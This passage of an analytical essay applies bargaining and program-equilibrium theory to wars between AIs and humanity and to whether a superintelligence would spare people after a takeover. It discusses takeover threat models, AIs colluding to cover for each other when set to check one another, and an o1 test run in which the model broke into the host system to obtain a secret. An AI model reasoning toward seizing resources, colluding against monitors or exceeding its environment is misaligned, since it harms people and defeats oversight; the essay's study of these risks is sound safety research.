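Restraint is the better choice for Row only if it thinks Column is more likely than not to show restraint too. Human enemies can build that confidence because both have cities and civilians to lose. AIs might have neither, and the data centers they run on may be inside human cities. Goldstein fears that if AIs have nothing comparable for humans to threaten or spare, both sides would drift toward total war.

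Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and designing AIs to reason more like people. The last suggestion is an argument against diversity between people and AIs, since their differences make misjudgment and escalation more likely. But he also suggests giving AIs a wide range of architectures to make it harder for them to combine against humanity. His argument therefore favors AIs that resemble people but differ from one another, which may be hard to achieve.

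His case that the risk is high seems strongest on power shifts. Fast, uneven growth in capability is easy to observe, and Powell's model shows why it could lead even well-informed rivals to fight. The argument about disagreement is more speculative, and his case as a whole doesn't establish a probability of war.

Goldstein says his model wouldn't apply to an AI dramatically stronger than humanity, because the stronger side would lose almost nothing by fighting. He compares this to the way people don't bargain with the ants whose hills they step on. The only commenter on *Will AI and humanity go to war*, the forum post that introduced his paper, went further and likened AI doom to a hurricane or an asteroid, with which nobody can negotiate.

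### States racing to superintelligence

States could also go to war over AI without any AI choosing to fight. Suppose one state is close to building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. This might give the state a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to get its way against all others combined. The state could promise to share the benefits, and its rivals might much prefer that to war. But once it had such an advantage, nobody could punish it for breaking the promise, so the rivals might attack while they still could. People often call this pre-emptive war, but in Powell's terms it is preventive, because the rivals would be acting on a coming loss of power, not the benefit of striking first.

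The enormous stakes would make the problem worse. Suppose the present is worth 100 units, the period after superintelligence is worth 900, and the state that is behind expects to get none of the 900. Peace is then worth at most 100 units to that state. Even if it lost 200 units by fighting, twice everything now in dispute, it would do better to attack if it had more than a 30% chance of winning all 1,000.

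Secrecy would add to the danger. Satellites can show roughly how large a rival's data centers are, but not what algorithms are running inside. Better intelligence might calm a state that had overestimated its rival, but it might also prompt the state to attack by revealing that the rival was only months from success.

### What better information and reasoning could fix

Optimists reply that a lack of information and trust leads to war, and that advanced AI could supply much of both. *AI prediction services and risks of war* gives the example of reconnaissance satellites, which already leave states with fewer military secrets. Better forecasts of who would win a war might similarly leave less room for bluffing.

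A Thucydides trap occurs when a rising power frightens a declining one into war. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay that credits its central idea to Buck Shlegeris, proposes that rivals escape the trap by handing their weapons to AI systems that both trust to enforce an agreement. The rivals' own AIs could jointly train a successor, inspect one another's weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), or hold weights in joint custody. The checks wouldn't have to be perfect, since each side only has to prefer the deal to the alternative, which might be war or falling hopelessly behind.

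This would directly address the commitment problem and make secrets safer to share. The essay also takes some difficulties seriously. Inspecting a model doesn't reliably show how it will behave, someone could sabotage the jointly trained system, and every method of verification needs verifying too. Faster change would make commitment harder when it mattered most. A successful deal might also lock in the existing distribution of power, however unjust.

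Better information alone is a weaker remedy. In the example with 100 units now and 100 later, A and B have no secrets from each other, and A still attacks. Better reasoning also doesn't make a spiteful agent less spiteful. *Freeing Thucydides* treats agents that value each other's losses as a rather contrived exception, but that judgment is too hasty if competitive training can produce such agents.

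One reader of the essay objected that as the stakes rise, the parties may find the chance of losing intolerable and start a war before any such agreement is ready. To prevent this, AI would have to improve the parties' ability to coordinate faster than it raised the risk that one of them would take everything. In Powell's terms, an enforcer protects the declining side only if it is in place before the balance of power shifts.

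## Can advanced agents make promises that bind?

The wars in Powell's models start because one side would later gain by breaking a promise. People secure promises with courts, hostages and reputations, but these do little against a party that will soon be too strong to punish. Software agents might have other options. An AI could show a rival the code that determines its behavior, or hand over a copy of itself for the rival to test. Two AIs could also build a third together and put it in charge of their deal.

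### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a computer program to play on its behalf. Each program can read the other's text before choosing. One player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

With the payoffs used earlier, B gets 3 points by submitting an exact copy. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. So B can't improve on the copy, and by the same reasoning neither can A. The two programs form a program equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by switching programs alone. The players cooperate even though they meet only once. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) has since tested language models in games of this kind.

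Unlike repeated play, this works even if a betrayal would eliminate the victim, because the punishment comes in the same round. A's program never cooperates with a program that is about to betray it, so it doesn't matter how much B would gain from betraying a cooperator. Fearon's gunslingers could leave each other alone if each could read the other's intentions and neither could change them afterwards.

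It doesn't guarantee a good deal, though, because two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium. Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain much the same range of payoffs as repeated play between patient players. That range includes the lopsided arrangement in which A averages 4 points and B averages 1.5, which no longer depends on how patient B is.

Cooperating only with exact copies is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program's code could make two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) warned that a population of such programs would be "akin to an all-out war between incompatible cliques". Avoiding that conflict would require a monoculture, in which all the programs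 share one design.

### Cooperating without being identical

Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that respond to what another program does, regardless of how its code is written. Their FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the rules of proof are sound, no program can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it.

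It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet, since each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. A result in logic called Löb's theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. A proof of P would give each FairBot a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and P would be true. The system can establish this from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. Both FairBots therefore find a proof and cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages.

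No real program can search through proofs forever, but a version with a limit on proof length also works if the limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives the theory of these limited programs a computer-checked foundation.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that would cooperate with anyone, earning 3 points when it could have earned 5. Barasz and colleagues considered this a flaw and designed PrudentBot, which also requires proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits unconditional cooperators, which is discouraging for anyone who expects capable agents to reward goodwill. It would not distinguish between a party that is too weak to retaliate and one that is too kind to do so.

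*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) replaces the proof with a simulation. Its program cooperates outright with some small probability. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent acts against it and does the same. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on. But if the probability is 5%, the chain ends after 20 programs on average. The last program cooperates and each earlier one copies the next, so both original programs cooperate. A program that always defects against this one gets 5 points 5% of the time and 1 point otherwise, or 1.2 on average, compared with the 3 it could have had by cooperating. Oesterheld compares the method to tit for tat.

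Simulation seems better suited to modern AI than proof. Anyone with a copy of a large neural network can run it, but it may be impossible to prove anything useful about its output, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. But with three players, each program has to simulate two others. If it does so 95% of the time, each simulation starts an average of 1.9 more, and the process can go on forever. Cooper and colleagues solved this with a shared sequence of random numbers that makes all the programs stop at the same depth. They also proved that without shared randomness, simulation can't sustain everything that Tennenholtz's programs can.

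The simulated program must also be unable to tell the trial run from the actual game. Otherwise, it could cooperate in the trial run and defect in the game.

### Promises that depend on other promises

The same reasoning applies to contracts and hired representatives. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a divorce in which each spouse can hire a tough or a flexible lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate only with other flexible lawyers. If the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, each spouse does at least as well with a flexible lawyer as with a tough one, whichever kind the other spouse hires, and two flexible lawyers cooperate.

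Kalai and colleagues proved that every two-player game has a set of "commitment devices" like these whose equilibria cover all the feasible payoffs that give each player at least the minimum the other can hold it to. Because the devices can include joint lotteries, two factions that want the same holy site could draw lots for it and commit in advance to accept the result. Powell thought real factions couldn't make that commitment.

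The theorem makes the strong assumption that each device can respond to whatever device the other side chose and always gives a definite answer. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other by $50, they can't both keep their promises. To prevent this, a device must respond to the other side's advertisement rather than to the resulting price. The theorem also assumes that committing is voluntary but can't be undone.

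*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extended this result to agents with secrets. In one of its examples, a country could avoid a war by letting its rival's inspectors see how strong its army is, but the inspectors would also learn which of two sites is its weak point. Suppose the rival would gain 5 units by attacking the weak site and lose 8 by attacking the other. If it had to guess, it would lose 1.5 units on average, so it wouldn't attack either site. After an inspection, it would attack the weak site and gain 5. So even a strong country may refuse inspection and end up at war.

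If agents have devices that disclose their secrets only to rivals committed not to exploit them, they can sustain any feasible payoffs that leave each agent at least as well off, given what it privately knows, as it would be if the others punished it. The proof assumes that agents can't fake what they disclose, initially agree on how likely each possible secret is, and share a source of randomness. They must also be able to share secrets with one another while withholding them from any agent that cheats.

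DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither today's AI systems nor human institutions meet these conditions. They also note that an agent that shows its code may reveal its secrets. To prevent this, they suggest that agents put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies can inspect one another but can report only what the commitment devices decided. If a copy tries to pass on anything else, the box deletes its contents.

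### Building a successor together

Two agents could also stop being rivals by merging. In the earlier example of a rising power, there were 200 units to divide, but A could get 130 by attacking, which would leave B with 50. Suppose they instead hand all their power to a jointly built successor, with instructions to spend 140 units on A's goal and 60 on B's. Each does better than war by 10 units. B's growing strength no longer threatens the deal, because B has given its power to the successor.

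If the successor's goal is a weighted mixture of A's and B's goals, B may get nothing. Suppose the successor values each of A's paperclips at 0.7 points and each of B's staples at 0.3. If paperclips and staples take the same resources to make, it will make only paperclips. B gets a share only if extra paperclips become less valuable as they pile up, or if some resources are better suited to staples. Otherwise, A and B must specify the division themselves or draw lots over which goal the successor pursues.

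They would still have to bargain over the division, since any split that gives A between 130 and 150 units is at least as good as war for both. Neither should give up its power before checking that the successor has the agreed goals and that the other side isn't holding anything back. Merging therefore depends on inspection as much as the other methods do.

### How good the inspection has to be

Suppose B's program spots a defector with probability *t* and never mistakes a cooperator for one. A defector gets 5 points if it goes unnoticed and 1 if it is caught, which averages 5 − 4*t*. Cooperating is worth 3, so the program has to catch at least half of defectors to make defecting no better than cooperating. If an unnoticed betrayal were worth 100 points, it would have to catch about 98% of them. Imperfect checks may be good enough for ordinary deals, but probably not for one where a single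 successful betrayal would give the betrayer a decisive strategic advantage.

Duclaux and colleagues studied partial transparency by giving programs only a probabilistic belief about their opponent's code. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation. They regard this as a potential danger, because two AIs that people rely on to check each other's work could "cooperate" by covering for each other. They suggest controlling how much AI agents can learn about one another, but this would also make it harder for the agents to reach binding agreements that keep the peace.

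For now, it is hard to predict an agent's behavior by inspecting it. Its network's weights are a poor guide, and tests on a copy cover only the situations that someone thought to try. An agent also has to show that the code it shared is the code it runs. DiGiovanni and Clifton add that AIs trained separately may be unable to understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. In that case, differences in design would make peace harder to secure.

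### Racing to commit

A device that makes promises credible can also make threats credible. An agent might demand 80 units and threaten a ruinous war if refused, but its rival may suspect that it would back down. The threat becomes much more believable if the agent has handed the decision to a program that can't back down. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) notes that Schelling argued in 1956 that irreversible commitments can benefit a bargainer by serving as threats.

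Binding promises can lead to a commitment race, in which each side tries to commit before the other does. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, with a delay before the other can verify it. Suppose there are 100 units, the AIs would split them evenly if neither committed, and a fight would leave each with 20. An AI that visibly commits first gets 60, because its rival would rather take 40 than fight. If both commit before seeing the other's commitment, they fight.

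Let *s* be the probability that the rival commits to the same demand without seeing this AI's commitment. Committing is worth 60 − 40*s* on average. Waiting is worth 50 − 10*s*, since the AI that waits gets 40 if its rival commits and 50 otherwise. Committing is better if *s* is below one third. The temptation to commit is therefore strongest early on, when the rival probably hasn't committed yet and neither AI has had much time to learn about the other or look for a safer option.

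Agents that can read each other's code may still fail to cooperate. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two people whose AI assistants are arranging a meeting. Each person has a favorite slot, worth 3 to that person and 1 to the other, and if the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting. A person who expects the other's program to give way to a stubborn one will submit a stubborn program. If both people do this, they never meet. The programs' ability to read each other doesn't prevent this, because each owner had to choose a program before knowing what the other would submit.

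### Making failure less costly

The theorems about commitment show that good deals are available, but not which one the agents will choose. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) proposed a partial remedy in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off as the original bargaining would have, whatever its outcome. The agents don't need to agree on what is fair, or even predict how the original bargaining would have gone.

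In the earlier example, two sides each choose whether to demand 70 of 100 units or be flexible. Suppose each side now has a representative who makes that choice. The sides agree to toss a coin for the whole prize, instead of fighting, if both representatives demand 70. They also instruct the representatives to treat the coin toss as if it were as bad as war.

| What the representatives choose | Without the agreement (A, B) | With the agreement (A, B) |
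|---|---|---|
| Both are flexible | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Only A demands 70 | 70, 30 | 70, 30 |
| Only B demands 70 | 30, 70 | 30, 70 |
| Both demand 70 | 20, 20 | 50, 50 on average |

The last instruction makes the agreement safe. If the representatives knew that a clash was harmless, both would always demand 70 units, and each side would average 50. A side that expected to get 70 because its rival would back down would then refuse to sign. With the instruction in place, the representatives face the same choice as before, and a side whose rival would have backed down still gets its 70.

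This assumes that the representatives never choose an option that is worse whatever the other does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each side's instructions must also depend on the other side giving matching ones, or one side could cheat by telling its representative to fight. Checking what a representative is really aiming for could be hard. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks for safe improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards.

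In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) get a similar result by changing the real payoffs, so nobody has to pretend that a harmless outcome is terrible. Their example is a version of Chicken in which each player can dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and itself nothing, but it always does better by swerving.

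The players agree to write down "dare" or "swerve" and commit to acts and payments that depend on what they wrote. If only the first player writes "dare", for example, the second concedes and the first pays it 3 of the 8 points, leaving them with 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they sometimes both dare and sometimes both swerve, with probabilities that give each −2 on average. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the incentives are unchanged, and no outcome is worse for either player. In both versions of the game, a player should dare only if it thinks the chance that the other will dare is below one in six.

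Sauerberg and Oesterheld also show that if the players can make deals with an outside party, who in effect bets on the result, a safe improvement exists for almost any game in which one side's gain isn't always the other's loss. In tests on randomly generated games, their methods found improvements much more often than earlier ones.

An agent might still refuse to sign because it fears that making failure less harmful will weaken its bargaining position. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that it has no reason to refuse a fairly modest safety net under certain assumptions, mainly that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. In the meeting example, there is also a third slot, worth 1 to each person, and programs willing to renegotiate can fall back on it if they clash. Each person would also have got 1 by giving in, so the safety net makes a failed negotiation no worse than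 giving in.

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements, but it worries that agents may demand more once they know that failure will harm them less, or insist on different improvements, which would recreate the original dispute. Agents may also make hasty commitments that rule these improvements out. One such improvement is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that an AI gives its successor so that threats will target it instead of what the AI originally cared about. Developers might sensibly forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval. But if a war between AIs had killed everyone who could give approval, the surviving AI could not adopt a surrogate goal.

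Safe improvements of this kind don't shift bargaining power, so strong agents might accept them, but weak agents gain little from them. In the earlier case where A had a 99% chance of winning a war, B could get at most 1.5 units out of 100 in a peaceful deal. A would have no reason to promise B more than that, even if it could make a perfectly binding promise.

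## Would a far stronger AI have reason to spare the weaker side?

In Fearon's model, the weaker side's share can shrink toward zero as the gap in power widens. Goldstein didn't apply the model to an AI far stronger than humanity. An AI that strong might still spare people because they were useful to it, because destroying them wasn't worth the trouble, because it cared about them slightly, or because it feared that someone stronger would punish it.

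### An agent that uses whatever it can reach

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built their formal model partly to answer Waser and Hall. The model divides the universe into regions, and an agent can change a region's state by acting there. The actions it can take depend on the resources it commits to the region, and an action can use up resources or produce more. Resources include energy, matter and technology. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and chooses the plan with the highest total value across regions.

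An agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes its total utility. Such an agent may still have reason to use the region, which may offer what the paper calls a "cheap lunch", a plan that returns all the resources it uses and yields extra. For example, solar panels eventually return the energy it took to make them. Theorem 2 shows that if the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it ever could without them, every optimal plan extracts resources from the region.

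Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares a little about the region. Suppose the agent can get at most 100 points elsewhere without the region's resources and 104 with them, and that it values the best state of the region only 3 points more than the worst. It will still extract resources, because it gains 4 points elsewhere and loses at most 3 in the region. If the difference between the best and worst states were 5 points, the theorem wouldn't determine what the agent would do.

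These theorems show only that the agent will get something out of the region, which it could do by trading with the people who live there. Whether it trades with them or takes their resources depends on which yields more. The comparison is easy to work out in the paper's toy example, the Bit Universe, where each region is a row of bits, each set to 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit of energy to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values.

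Suppose people live in a region of four bits that the agent doesn't value, and the only region it values contains four 0s. If it leaves the people alone, it can score at most 2, by burning two of its own 0s for the energy to flip the other two. If it burns all four of the people's bits, it can flip all four 0s and score 4.

Now suppose the people can give the agent 3 units of energy, without losing any bits, in exchange for being left alone. The agent can then score 3, which is better than ignoring them but worse than stripping their region. For trade to beat stripping, the people would need to be more productive and the agent would need more uses for the energy. With eight 0s to flip and 6 units on offer, the agent scores 7 by trading and only 6 by stripping the region. Even then the people aren't safe, because the agent values only the final state. It could collect the 6 units, then burn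 two of the people's bits and flip all eight 0s.

Cooperation therefore lasts only while it yields more than seizing resources would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that Waser is right if trade is the easiest way for a machine to get resources from people, but they think that assumption is reasonable only while the machine isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

Even an agent that values the people's region will turn nearly every bit there into a 1 or burn it for energy. People who liked their particular mix of 0s and 1s will lose it whether or not the agent cares about the region.

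The model leaves out a lot, as the paper acknowledges. It has a single agent that always finds the best possible plan, and it treats anyone else as a predictable part of the environment. Nobody in the Bit Universe fights back. If the people with four bits could destroy 3 units of the agent's energy before losing, the agent would net 1 unit from attacking them and score 2, no better than if it had left them alone. The result depends on the agent being so much more powerful that resistance destroys almost none of its energy.

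### What other species suggest

A more hopeful argument comes from ecology, where a much stronger species usually doesn't wipe out a weaker one, even when their interests conflict. Sometimes both gain from coexisting. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking their young, apparently because the monkeys help them find rodents. People could probably exterminate bees, but they need bees to pollinate crops.

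In other cases, avoiding an enemy is easier than destroying it. Divers swim away from jellyfish, and nobody has tried to rid the oceans of them. Criminal gangs often look for new markets instead of fighting until their rivals are destroyed, partly because desperate people can do a lot of damage. Most often, the stronger species ignores the weaker one, as people ignore plankton.

According to this argument, greater ability also doesn't change how likely an AI is to exterminate people. An AI that could exterminate people more easily could also avoid them or work with them more easily, so extermination needn't become more attractive relative to those options.

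That last step is wrong, because the value of what people occupy doesn't fall along with the resources needed to exterminate or avoid them. Suppose that exterminating people would take 10 units of an AI's resources, avoiding them would take 2, and their land is worth 5 to it. Extermination loses 5 units and avoidance loses 2, so the AI avoids people. If new technology cuts the resources needed for both by 90%, extermination gains 4 units and avoidance still loses 0.2.

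The three kinds of peace also hold up rather poorly when one side is much stronger. A useful partner is safe only while it is hard to replace. As Nate Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?*, the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the automobile, and many of those that remain are alive because people like horses. Avoidance depends on the weaker side being able to hurt the stronger one.

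Indifference may be the least reliable of the three. Plankton are fairly safe from people because people have no use for most of the ocean. Clearing rainforest has harmed many species, though the people who did it had nothing against them. According to the ecological argument, this kind of accidental destruction happens but is uncommon. That conclusion rests partly on the enormous number of species that people hardly ever encounter, which is weak evidence about an AI that could reach the whole planet and find a use for most of it.

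### Less than a billionth of the Sun

Soares rejects the argument, sometimes made by optimists, that an AI would have no need of Earth because space is so large. He argues that an indifferent AI could use both the Sun and the biosphere, and would have reason to use the biosphere if it contained more energy than it took to extract. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate roughly that an average square meter of land receives 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on it holds about 100 million joules, or ten days' worth of sunlight. An AI could also kill people without touching Earth, by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors and letting the planet freeze.

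Leaving a gap in the collectors would cost very little. Earth has a radius *r* of about 6,400 kilometers and is a distance *d* of about 150 million kilometers from the Sun. Its share of the Sun's light is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere with radius *d*:

π*r*² / 4π*d*² = *r*² / 4*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

That is less than half a billionth. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky compared it to $77 of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that doesn't mean he will. Similarly, an AI with no interest in people would have no reason to give up even so small a share.

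The gap might have to be larger than this, because Earth moves. If the AI couldn't make the gap follow the planet, it would have to leave a band open along the whole orbit, taking up about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, almost 100,000 times as much. Keeping human bodies alive without the rest of the biosphere would take far less energy. Yudkowsky notes that a person runs on 100 watts, so 800 billion watts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth, would be enough for eight billion people.

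Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, drew a different lesson from how few resources it would take to spare humanity. In a comment on Soares's post, he guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Even a tiny preference for having people alive, or for having them dead, would outweigh that gain. A trillionth of the world's resources is roughly $100 a year, and human societies spend more than that on minor concerns such as preserving landscapes, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

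Theorem 3 compares what an AI could gain from a region's resources with how much it cares about the region. If the gain is a billionth of everything the AI could have, the theorem doesn't apply when the AI cares about people by more than that fraction. Soares and Christiano could therefore agree on the theorem and still disagree about what would happen to people.

Christiano didn't think this made people safe. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, and thought the most likely cause was a war between powerful AIs. Keeping Earth livable might delay an AI's expansion by about a month. An AI with no rivals would lose only about a billionth of all resources from that delay, but one racing a rival could lose a large share by starting late. If the delay cut its share from 51% to 50%, it would lose a hundredth of all resources, ten million times as much. Christiano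 also thought a fairly weak AI might kill many people during a takeover because it had no safer way to win.

How much a superintelligence would give up by sparing people depends on when it has to do so. Earth is a negligible part of what it might eventually control, but nearly everything it has at first. Conflict between AIs would make those early resources much more valuable, and could kill people even if none of the AIs were hostile to them.

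All of this assumes that an AI would bother to collect the last billionth. Yudkowsky expects it to, because AI companies want systems that solve hard problems, and such systems don't give up easily. His example is o1, a 2024 model that OpenAI tested by having it break into a server and retrieve a secret, but the server had failed to start. The model found a way into the system running the test, launched a new copy of the server and made it print the secret. This is good evidence that training produces persistence, but a system can persist at a task without seeking unlimited resources. Yudkowsky also argues that even a lazy AI might build a successor that wasn't lazy, to save itself work.

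### What slight concern would buy

Yudkowsky and Soares don't deny that an AI which cared about people would have enough resources to spare them. Yudkowsky was answering people who thought the size of the solar system would protect humanity even from an AI that didn't care. Several readers of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the Less Wrong version of his essay, thought he had picked a weak argument to rebut. One of them also disliked the comparison with Arnault, arguing that people would be more like the founder of a small company that Arnault had seized and made enormously profitable, asking for the company's original $77 a year as a pension rather than a gift. Another reader pointed out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity.

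The charity example supports Yudkowsky's argument about as much as it weakens it. Arnault gives money away, but to causes he has chosen. If he gave away $77 at a time, his money would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more possible uses for $77 than that. People therefore need a reason to expect an AI to care about *them*, not just to have some minor interests.

Christiano's reason was that humans, the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, care somewhat about weaker creatures. He thought people would collectively spend more than a millionth of their resources on what those creatures want. Nobody has shown that human kindness required especially unusual conditions. AI systems also learn by imitating people, and developers train them to behave kindly. Christiano didn't think this proved AIs would be kind, but he saw no basis for near certainty that they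 wouldn't be.

Soares replied that there are many ways to care about what a weak creature wants, and most of them might not help it. An AI could grant people's wishes and let them ruin themselves, as a teenager might ruin himself if someone made all of his current opinions permanent. It might also improve people until they were no longer recognizably human. Christiano answered that anyone who was really trying to help would notice if people regarded the help as no better than murder, and would try something else. Soares partly accepted this and became more inclined to think that an AI would keep people around and alter them instead of killing them all.

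He and Yudkowsky still reject the hopeful conclusion. In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer the question *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* with "Not in the way that matters." They argue that niceness doesn't lie on a single scale, so an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice. It could have many slightly human-like preferences, most of which wouldn't lead to a future people would enjoy.

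Two further problems came up in the Less Wrong discussion. An AI might care enough about people to spend one dollar on each of them, but keeping a person alive could cost more than that in an economy that was dismantling the planet for materials. And if an AI can pick up a trillionth part of kindness from people, it could also pick up a trillionth part of cruelty. One reader thought a slightly human-like AI might therefore be worse than a completely indifferent one, since it could also spare the resources to act on a faint desire to watch its enemies suffer.

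Christiano seems right that mercy is possible because sparing the weaker side would take few resources, and that confident predictions of extinction need an argument about what AIs will want. Soares and Yudkowsky seem right that an AI would need a fairly specific kind of concern to show such mercy. Other informed people have also been unsure. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, first estimated a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people after taking over. He later lowered this to around 20%, with a 40% chance that it would kill more than half. A question posted on Less Wrong in September 2024, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, described the dispute as unresolved.

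### Fear of something stronger

Waser's other hope was that an AI would hold back because something "bigger and smarter" might object. This argument, too, is helped by how little the AI would give up by sparing people. Let *c* be the amount it would give up, *p* the probability that someone would punish it for destroying them, and *L* the loss it would then suffer, with *c* and *L* measured as fractions of everything the AI could have. The AI does better by sparing people if *pL* is greater than *c*. If the punishment is the loss of everything, *L* is 1, and with *c* at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, a one-in-two-billion chance of punishment would be enough.

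In *Message to Any Future AI*, Alexey Turchin (2021) addressed about forty arguments of this general kind to the AI itself, reasoning that an AI trying to improve itself would read whatever people had written about AI. He asked it to spend a millionth of its resources on benevolence. He calculated that if the AI controlled a galaxy, this would give humanity the energy of 100,000 stars. He also estimated that publishing the message raised humanity's chance of survival by roughly one percentage point, which seems optimistic.

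The stronger party that the AI fears could be another AI built later on Earth. This may be the weakest version of the argument, because people are most likely to build that rival. Soares gives this risk as a separate reason for an AI to kill everyone, since a civilization that has produced one superintelligence can produce another. Carl Shulman, who largely agreed with Christiano, replied that an advanced AI would have the resources to assign several superintelligent guards to every person. If so, it could stop people from building a rival without killing them, but they would live under permanent guard.

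One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that an AI might spare humanity to protect its reputation with alien AIs. The reader thought they would care less about the ethics of destroying humanity than about whether an AI that had betrayed its creators was a risky partner, just as other billionaires might avoid dealing with Arnault if he were known for ruining people who had helped him. An AI might need millions of years to become sure that it was alone, the reader argued, and by then the atoms in human bodies would be a trivial part of its wealth. But aliens might judge an AI mainly by how it treated its equals, since people don't usually refuse to do business with someone for killing bacteria.

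The most developed proposals involve simulations. In 2007, as Turchin reports, Rolf Nelson publicly promised that if people ever controlled a friendly superintelligence, he would have it simulate the hostile AIs that might have arisen instead and switch off any that destroyed their simulated humans. A real hostile AI could not tell whether it was in one of these simulations, so it would have a reason to spare humans. David Matolcsi defended what he considered the strongest argument of this type in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024).

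Christiano suggested a version with rewards. Suppose people keep control in one history out of ten and an AI takes over in the other nine. In the history where people keep control, they simulate AIs that believe they have won, and they give a share *s* of the real universe to AIs that spare their simulated humans. Consider an AI that can't tell these ten situations apart and considers them equally likely. If it spares people, it gives up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the universe in nine of them and gains *s* in the tenth, which is worthwhile if *s* is more than about 4 × 10⁻⁹. Most people would gladly give up four billionths of the universe to insure against extinction.

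The proposal has a commitment problem. People who had survived would no longer need the insurance, and they would have to give up real planets to honor a promise made long before. Matolcsi admits he might feel much less strongly about the promise after a million years of safety. Turchin answers that the AI wouldn't know whether people would keep the promise either, and might act on an even chance that they would. The proposal also works only if people keep control in some histories, so it depends on some chance of solving the problem it is meant to insure against.

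### What would the watchers want?

Nick Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) gives the most general account of who might be watching. Bostrom uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever beings have the preferences and agreements that dominate at the largest scale. They might be galactic civilizations, superintelligences, the makers of a simulation or gods. He thinks such a host probably exists, since the universe may be infinite, one of many, or a simulation. Its members could influence places they can't reach by predicting how an AI there would act and treating things it cared about elsewhere accordingly.

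If the host has norms, Bostrom expects a superintelligence to understand them better than people do and to follow them where that is prudent. The host resembles Waser's enforcer, except that Bostrom doesn't assume it is on humanity's side. He thinks it may be objectionable to care only about the welfare of humans and other life on Earth. He also thinks the host might prefer that humanity fail to control its AI, if most of the host's members are AIs that escaped their own makers' intentions and such AIs tend to end up with the same goal. Or the host might want humanity to succeed, for example because uncontrolled AIs tended to have competing and insatiable goals.

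The formula for restraint needs another term because, while some watchers might punish an AI for killing people, others might punish it for sparing them. The AI's reason for mercy depends on the difference between the two probabilities. If both are one in a million, they cancel, and the AI has no reason to give up anything to spare people. If the probability of punishment is 1.001 in a million for killing and exactly one in a million for sparing, the difference is one in a billion, which is enough to make mercy worthwhile again. It is hard to see how even a superintelligence could estimate the wishes of unknown beings that precisely.

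Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this objection in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, also in their book's supplement. They see no particular reason why simulators would favor AIs that treat people well, and suggest that an alien might be upset if the AI didn't kill the people. They add that people on an AI's home planet control resources it would find very useful early on, so *c* may be much larger than the share of sunlight suggests.

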